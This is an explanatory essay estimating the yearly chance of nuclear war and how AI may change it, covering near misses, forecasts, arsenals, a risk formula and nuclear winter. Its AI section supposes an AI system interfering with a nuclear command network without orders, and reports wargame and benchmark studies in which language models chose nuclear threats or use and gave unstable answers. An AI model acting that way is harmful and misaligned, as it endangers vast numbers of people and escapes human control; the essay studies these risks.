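Tension was already high on 26 September 1983, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. That day, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, distrusted the new system, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

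The submarine incident of the Cuban crisis is harder to interpret. American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and only the refusal of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented a launch. Baum and colleagues report both these accounts and others in which Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to firing. Historians who accept the first version can reasonably call the incident one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, but in the second version the crew kept control, even though the incident was frightening.

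Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars, and note that experts disagree about how close they came. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

In a fault tree, frequent near misses raise the estimate of how often initiating events occur. But if people caught every alarm in time, the chance of an alarm leading to war must be fairly low. If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 1 in 550. At 5% each it would have been 1 in 22, and at 1% each, better than even. So the average incident was probably much less dangerous than the most alarming accounts imply, although a few may have been far worse than average. Even a 1% chance each is not reassuring, because 60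 such incidents in 72 years would mean a risk of about 0.8% a year.

The survivorship problem applies here too, since an incident that had led to a war nobody survived could not be on the list. What stopped each alarm matters more in practice. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty when it had detected the rising moon. Officers dismissed the alarm partly because no other warning system had gone off. That safeguard worked as its designers intended and would probably work again. Petrov's judgment is weaker evidence of safety, because another officer in his place might have passed the warning up the chain. Even then, war would have come only if Soviet leaders had believed the warning and ordered a launch.

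Safeguards can also fail together. Two independent checks that each miss one false alarm in ten will both miss only one in a hundred. In a crisis, though, the same fear leads both the radar operator and the president to believe a false alarm, so the joint failure rate could be much closer to one in ten. A fault tree that multiplies peacetime failure rates will therefore underestimate the risk during a crisis.

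### What forecasters think

Forecasters can combine the historical record, the near misses and the news. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of such forecasts, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. To avoid recruiting only like-minded people, the researchers asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would agree with them and two who would not. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

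The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and a sample of the American public at 10%. Participants divided the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries: Russia and NATO (slightly higher than the rest), China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

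They also estimated how events would change the risk. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it, though experts gave only a 5% chance of such fighting by 2030. Experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and expected it to double the risk. Iran acquiring nuclear weapons, which also had a 25% chance, would raise the risk by half. The median participant thought a summit between rival states would not change the risk.

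The table converts these and other forecasts into yearly rates.

| Event | Forecasters | Median forecast | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detonation as an act of war by 2050 | Metaculus, 2025 | 25% | 1.2% |
| Any use in combat by 2047 | 11 experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | Williams and colleagues, experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
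| More deaths than the Second World War, within 25 years | 50 security experts, 2015 | 5% | 0.2% |
| A tenth of humanity or more dead by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.1% |
| A tenth of humanity or more dead by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |

(Williams and colleagues report the 2015 poll in two ways. A second version, 6.8% by 2030, would more than double its yearly rate.)

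The expert figures fall as the event gets larger, as they should, but the superforecasters' figures don't. Two groups of superforecasters gave about the same yearly rate to wars killing ten million people and to wars killing 800 million. The more likely explanation is that nobody can distinguish very small probabilities with much precision, but the superforecasters may think that any war that kills ten million would probably go on to kill hundreds of millions.

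We also don't know whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. Superforecasters have the better track record, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues point out. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who are worried about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. We can't settle this soon by checking outcomes. In 2005, the median respondent in Senator Richard Lugar's survey of 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but there would be an 80% chance of that even if the estimate was right.

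The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) measures disagreement between skilled forecasters and specialists to gauge how uncertain their forecasts are. By this measure, the fivefold gap between the medians in the 2024 survey is a lower limit on the uncertainty, because people can agree and still all be wrong.

Short-range forecasts are a little higher. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, professional forecasters recruited by Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, with an accident or false alarm as the most likely cause. In May 2026, Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a small play-money market, stood at 2%. Real money might give better incentives, but Polymarket removed its market on a nuclear detonation within hours, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.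 Markets also have their own survivorship problem, because nobody could collect on a bet that civilisation will end.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual count, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Missiles and aircraft carried 4,012, of which between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia had 5,420 warheads in total, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60 (SIPRI, 2026).

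The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling slightly because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising too. China's arsenal is expanding fastest and could pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

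No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals since February 2026, when New START, the last agreement capping American and Russian long-range weapons, expired. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. No negotiations had begun by December. In May 2026, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed document. The ban on nuclear testing is also under strain. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes American accusations that China carried out a small nuclear explosion in 2020 and that Russia has tested in secret.

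On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

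Larger arsenals mostly affect how bad a war would be. The chance of war depends more on how often nuclear states fight, how quickly they must decide and whether they can talk to each other. Recent news on these is mixed. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Russia has fired conventionally armed Oreshnik missiles at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. These missiles can also carry nuclear warheads, and anyone watching a launch may not know which kind is on board until it lands.

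None of this justifies a precise correction to the long-run rate, but it makes the lowest estimates less plausible. A fair baseline for any use of a nuclear weapon in war is about 1% a year, with a defensible range of 0.5% to 2.4%. For a war that kills more than ten million people, a reasonable middle estimate is 0.2% a year, with a range of 0.05% to 0.5%. That gives a 14% chance by 2100, with a range of 4% to 31%. For a full exchange between great powers, 0.1% a year, or about 7% by 2100, is consistent with both the expert forecasts and forecasters' expectation that one in ten nuclear wars would become that large.

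## Adjust the chance of nuclear war for AI

The baseline of about 1% a year for any use of a nuclear weapon in war rests on a historical record in which people judged the alarms, searched for the submarines and wrote the options papers. AI systems now do some of that work. They could change the rate by altering the warnings that reach leaders, exposing the weapons that states keep for retaliation, giving a state that is losing the AI race a reason to attack, and advising leaders in a crisis. There are serious counterarguments to all four concerns, and better warning might even make nuclear war less likely. Clashes that start between autonomous weapons could also lead to war.

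### Warning and decision support

A nuclear-armed state depends on a command network of satellites, radars, communication links and officers to detect attacks and carry orders. American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to track possible launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could make this work more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd readings from a failing sensor. These tools address a real danger, because technical failures have caused several false alarms.

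Detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, though. Missile tests provide data on launches, but there is no data on nuclear attacks between nuclear-armed states because none has ever happened. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Stanislav Petrov relied partly on such context when he dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

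People may also trust the software too much. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. In a fault tree, the risk from false alarms is the number of serious false alarms times the chance that people act on one. If a filter removes nine in ten false alarms, the risk falls by nine-tenths as long as officers stay as sceptical as before, but it does not fall at all if they become ten times as likely to act on each remaining alarm.

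An officer would be justified in believing a filtered alarm somewhat more, since a real attack would pass the filter too. If 1 serious alarm in 10,000 was real before filtering, about 1 in 1,000 would be real afterwards. There would still be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, but an officer who has watched the software perform well for years may find that hard to remember.

Agahi cites the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 as a warning from conventional war. The US military used AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The comparison with nuclear warning is loose, because the campaign involved thousands of targets, while a nuclear alarm would get the full attention of very senior people, although they would have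 only minutes to assess it.

Leaders may also have less time to decide. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to evade sensors and defences, could cut that to under ten minutes. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, before anyone had time to argue against them.

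AI could restore some of this time by processing the sensor data faster. Short warning is also not entirely new, because missile submarines near an enemy's coast could already strike within minutes during the Cold War. A state needs to decide within minutes only if it plans to launch before the incoming missiles land, so a state that is confident its submarines will survive can wait.

Attackers might also cause an alarm on purpose, or an AI system might do so without orders. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on a dialogue whose members want the US and Chinese governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Either government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other was behind it. A filter for missile tracks would not help, because the government would need to know who gave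 the order.

AI probably has only a small effect on the risk of nuclear war today. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They say nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat", although work continues on protecting the command network from hackers. But AI can affect nuclear decisions without entering that network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points to intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, which all shape what leaders believe about an opponent before any alarm sounds. The military must build, test and install better filtering before it could reduce the risk, while general-purpose analysis tools could start causing errors sooner.

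### Threats to the second strike

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Leaders who are sure of this capability can wait to find out whether an ambiguous alarm is real, but those who think an enemy could destroy their weapons on the ground have a reason to launch first in a crisis, or to launch on a warning that may be false.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several ways that AI could undermine a second strike. It might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or pinpoint every mobile missile launcher on land. It might also make missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first attack. The fear that AI could do any of this is dangerous even if it can't. A World Economic Forum (2018) article argued that an adversary facing a system able to "see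 everything" might become convinced that it could lose its ability to strike back, and would then scramble for a remedy by any means necessary.

Submarines are the hardest of these targets to find. Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, which bends with temperature and depth and can be masked by the noise of waves, ships and animals. AI can pick faint signals out of this noise, but only if they reach a sensor. The ocean covers about 360 million square kilometres, and a navy would have to keep sensors working across much of it while the enemy tried to destroy them.

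An attacker also has to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only 60% of the time, and a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. To be 99% sure of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each. But the chances might not be independent, because a new method that revealed one submarine could reveal others of the same design. Having ten submarines would then offer much less protection. The United Kingdom and France may each have only one missile submarine on patrol, which would give them far less protection.

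Mobile launchers are easier to find, and the war with Iran offers some evidence of how much easier. AI Frontiers describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles before American drones overhead could find and destroy them. One military analysis called this cycle a "90-second war", repeated over months. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks but still had to keep searching, so even a very fast search did not disarm Iran at once. Iran also could not keep American drones out of its airspace. Russia and China could keep them out much more effectively, at least at first, but North Korea and Pakistan have more reason to worry.

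Missile defence matters most when combined with a first strike. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of China's 620 warheads, 31 would remain, and a defence that stopped 80% of them would let about six through. Without the first strike, the same defence would let 124 through. President Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that missile defence is at best partly effective and provokes the other side to build more weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the same weakness in the Cold War's Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced a reliable shield despite heavy spending.

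States have plenty of countermeasures, such as building decoys, moving launchers more often, putting more submarines to sea, and using AI to deceive the enemy's AI. Hiding weapons may stay easier than finding them for a long time. But some countermeasures are dangerous, such as putting weapons on higher alert, letting lower-ranking officers launch them, or automating part of the retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automated threat may be more believable because it leaves leaders less room to back down, but for the same reason people would have less chance to stop a mistake.

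American policy gives rivals some reason to fear a disarming strike. The United States has long planned for "damage limitation", a massive strike to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the official leading a Pentagon review wants to emphasize this mission less but not drop it. He also wants more options for limited nuclear strikes in regional wars, which could make small-scale nuclear use more likely even as rivals grew less afraid of a disarming strike.

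Russia and the United States therefore seem unlikely to suddenly lose the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, but such a loss is harder to rule out for states with small arsenals. Leaders' fear of losing this ability probably affects the yearly chance of war more than the loss itself, because fear can lead them to put weapons on higher alert years before anyone can find their submarines.

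### Preventive attack over AI

A state might also start a war because it expects to lose the AI race. AI Frontiers argues that the AI race frightens the side that is behind more than earlier arms races did. Germany launched only 59% as many large warships as Britain between 1908 and 1912, yet its navy still mattered in the First World War, and China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads. With AI, leaders seem to think that whoever is behind will have no power at all, and that a rival that pulls ahead may stay ahead permanently. Russia's President Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, and the current American security strategy says that AI "will decide the future".

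Governments have considered preventive attacks on rivals before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. American and Israeli forces have attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

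*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to stop a rival racing for AI dominance, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI and endanger everyone if it loses control. Data centres are hard to defend, so the rival can expect sabotage before it finishes, which should discourage it from trying.

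The sabotage would start quietly and grow more violent only if it failed:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and study their facilities.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs or steal models.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that serve them.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

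Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough. They say that to keep the arrangement stable, each side would have to make clear what it would attack and when, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. Reckless regimes would also have to be kept from getting chips. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and they want governments to agree not to bury them.

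The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a state with a secure second strike loses nothing by waiting until it is attacked. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so waiting can be fatal. The state must also judge how close the rival is, which is harder than detecting a nuclear explosion because nobody can see from outside whether a training run is about to produce a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers notes that even benchmarks of AI ability are contested, and that arms races encourage exaggeration. In the 1950s, Americans believed they trailed the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles, but neither gap existed. A similar mistake under MAIM could lead to an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

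Sabotage might also fail and tempt the attacker to escalate. If the target has kept copies of its models or spread its work over many sites, a cyberattack delays it by only a few weeks. The attacker has then revealed its fears and still faces the same rival.

A defender of MAIM can answer that rivals will have these fears and cyberweapons with or without a written doctrine, so agreed limits can only help. This is partly persuasive, since states have spied on and hacked each other for decades without going to war over it, and a victim of covert sabotage can keep quiet and avoid having to retaliate. But the argument supports the inspections and clear limits much better than it supports the threat of physical attack. The plan would lower the chance of nuclear war if sabotage stayed covert, but raise it if leaders came to see bombing a rival's data centre as a normal option.

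This danger is mostly a transition risk, lasting while one side fears that another is about to gain a decisive lead. It could be gone within a decade if the lead never comes or if several states reach the same level. Its size is the product of three probabilities: that a nuclear-armed state comes to believe it is about to lose permanently, that it then attacks physically, and that the fighting becomes nuclear. For illustration, chances of 20%, 5% and 10% give 0.1% over the whole transition, while chances of 60%, 20% and 25% give 3%.

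### Advice from language models

Language models might advise leaders or their staff in a crisis, and several experiments have tested what they would advise. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

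At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it in one game (7% of its games), and Claude never reached it. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games (14%), both times because a simulated accident turned the lesser nuclear option it had chosen into all-out war.

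The models also never used any of the eight concessions available to them. A nuclear move made the opponent reduce its violence only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look like a much safer adviser.

The rules encouraged these results. Each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. No human players took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Payne says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

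*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

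The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of escalation answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a larger difference than the added sentences made, which was at most about 8 points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real military doctrines.

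The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, so stability does not guarantee restraint.

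The models' behaviour differed less than Payne's 95% and the benchmark's 2% suggest, because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use. The rules, the deadlines and the way each side responded to the other could account for the difference between 47% and 95%. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes another set of simulations in which the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. The design of a simulation clearly has a large effect on how warlike its models appear.

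Experiments like these can compare models with one another and show how much their answers depend on wording or deadlines, and whether a model answers consistently. They can't measure the chance that a real leader would use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', and their format leaves out steps that real advisers would suggest, such as sending private messages or asking for more information. When the researchers let models reject all the options on a sample of prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Evidence comparing models with people is limited, but in an earlier wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

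AI Frontiers raises the more basic objection that leaders will not hand over the most important decision of their lives to AI. Politicians are usually confident in their own judgment, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed trusting it with decisions about nuclear war would be in political trouble. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

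This is convincing about the launch order but weaker about what happens earlier, because leaders choose from options that other people have prepared. *Arms Control Today* warns that commanders under pressure may get menus of responses from an algorithm that omit creative solutions. If a model drafts the menu and includes a nuclear threat in one list out of five, the leader may never know that a second run would have left it out. The effect on the yearly rate is still likely to be modest, since advisers and generals can also give a president bad options, and other people can object.

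### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording.

| State | Promise |
|---|---|
| United States | To keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's nuclear decisions and for carrying them out (May 2026) |
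| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders (2026) |
| China | Affirmed with the United States the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) |
| United Kingdom | To maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times (June 2022) |
| France | To keep human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use (August 2022) |
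| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it (comments to the United Nations) |

The best-known of these promises is the joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. AI Frontiers argues that the promise was easy to make because neither leader would ever have considered handing the decision to AI. If so, the statement did little to change either government's behavior, though it may still make it harder for a later leader to reverse course.

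The American and French promises also cover the information that leads up to a decision, so they would apply to warning systems and analysis, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. A president who ordered a launch because faulty software reported an attack would still be keeping to that statement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, keeping a human in the loop has meant that people check the information from the command network, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision. Undue trust and short deadlines would weaken the checking in particular, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that control is still meaningful if people must rely on AI just to keep up.

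Governments also have not agreed on how to define human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about terms such as "human-in-the-loop", where a person must approve each action, and "human-on-the-loop", where a person can only step in to stop one. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

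An article in War on the Rocks says there is also no simple way to verify that a state is keeping its promise, because inspectors would have to read secret software rather than count missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends limits that each state imposes on itself, along with AI that helps people oversee nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular independent reviews of what could go wrong, including failures involving AI. A state could do this without trusting its rivals.

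There is some momentum toward further agreements. AI was on the agenda of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. For now, the promises are a good reason to give a low probability to a machine launching nuclear weapons on its own authority, but they give little reason to lower the estimated chance of a human launching them by mistake.

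### From mechanisms to a multiplier

A multiplier compares the yearly rate with AI to the rate without it, so a multiplier of 2 means that nuclear use is twice as likely in a given year. Guessing one number for everything hides the reasoning. It is better to divide the baseline into the kinds of war that AI would affect differently and then add any danger that is new:

r = b × [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂ × m₃] + a

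Here r is the adjusted yearly rate, b is the baseline, and w is the share of the baseline that comes from false alarms. The rest comes from crises and conventional wars that escalate. AI multiplies the false-alarm part by m₁ and the rest by both m₂, for fear about the second strike, and m₃, for advice from language models. The yearly chance of a nuclear war that starts with a preventive attack over AI is a, which is added because the baseline record contains no such attack.

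The two cases below are illustrations, not estimates. Both assume that false alarms account for 30% of the baseline. They spread the total risk of a preventive attack (0.1% or 3%) over a five-year transition.

| | Optimistic illustration | Pessimistic illustration |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (m₁) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Fear about the second strike (m₂) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Advice from language models (m₃) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
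| Preventive attack over AI (a) | 0.02% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Adjusted rate from a 1% baseline | 0.8% a year | 2.8% a year |
| Multiplier | 0.8 | 2.8 |

In the optimistic case, filters halve the danger from false alarms because officers stay sceptical, submarines stay hidden, and models help leaders think of ways out of a crisis. In the pessimistic case, people trust faulty warnings, fear for their arsenals, and find nuclear threats among their options more often. Each effect should be counted only once, so if shorter warning time has already raised m₁, it should not also raise m₂.

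How long the change lasts matters as much as its size. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 52% chance of nuclear use by 2100. If the danger of preventive attack ends after five years but the other effects continue, the chance is 44% in the optimistic case and 81% in the pessimistic case. If people fix the other problems within ten years and the annual risk returns to 1%, the pessimistic case falls to 59%. If the 44% and 81% cases are equally plausible, the chance is their average, 62%, which is the same as for a constant risk of about 1.3% a year. A multiplier of 1.3 is a fair starting point, since leaders can come to fear a rival's AI well before better warning systems are in service.

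Larger wars need a separate calculation, because a preventive attack over AI would probably involve great powers. The baseline for wars that kill more than ten million people is 0.2% a year. If half of the nuclear wars that began with a preventive attack became that large, the pessimistic rate during the five-year transition would be 0.73% a year, a multiplier of 3.7 instead of 2.8. The optimistic multiplier would stay at about 0.8. If the other effects lasted until 2100, the chance of such a war by then would be 11% in the optimistic case and 28% in the pessimistic one, compared with 14% at the baseline rate.

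## Estimate whether a nuclear war would be existential

At the baseline rate, a full nuclear exchange between great powers has about a 7% chance of happening by 2100. It would be existential only if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, the cooling ruined harvests, the famine brought down societies almost everywhere, and the survivors died out or never rebuilt. Climate scientists understand the middle steps fairly well, but researchers know much less about how modern cities burn and what people would do afterwards.

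### Blast, fallout and ultraviolet light

Today's arsenals could not kill everyone with explosions alone. Suh (2023) estimated that Russia could destroy about 65,000 square kilometres of land in a first strike, more than any other country could. That is 71% of the area of Portugal, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. Famine researchers have modelled a very large war in which 4,400 warheads hit cities in seven countries and directly kill 360 million people, less than 5% of the people now alive.

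Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosions, is deadliest near the targets and downwind of them. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions and deaths from fallout at about a tenth of that. It says environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, approaching the world's population.

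Smoke would also thin the ozone layer, which would let through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Famine after the same war could threaten 255 million people. An existential nuclear war would therefore have to do most of its damage through cold, hunger and social breakdown.

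### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

Rain and snow usually clear soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years, and sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. The amount that gets there is the product of four numbers:

stratospheric soot = detonations over cities × fuel burned by each × soot per tonne of fuel × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

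Suppose 1,000 detonations each burn two million tonnes of fuel, 2% of the fuel turns into soot, and half the soot reaches the stratosphere. That puts 20 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Halving the fuel burned per detonation and both fractions cuts this to 2.5 million tonnes, so modest disagreements about fires can change the predicted outcome from a catastrophe to a year of poor harvests.

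The main dispute concerns a fairly small war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) judged that a war with 100 such bombs would threaten the whole world through ozone loss and climate change. Studies of this war commonly assume that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, meaning global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities.

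When the team placed five million tonnes of soot directly at an altitude of 9 to 13 kilometres, its climate model gave much the same result as earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about how high-altitude soot affects the climate. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

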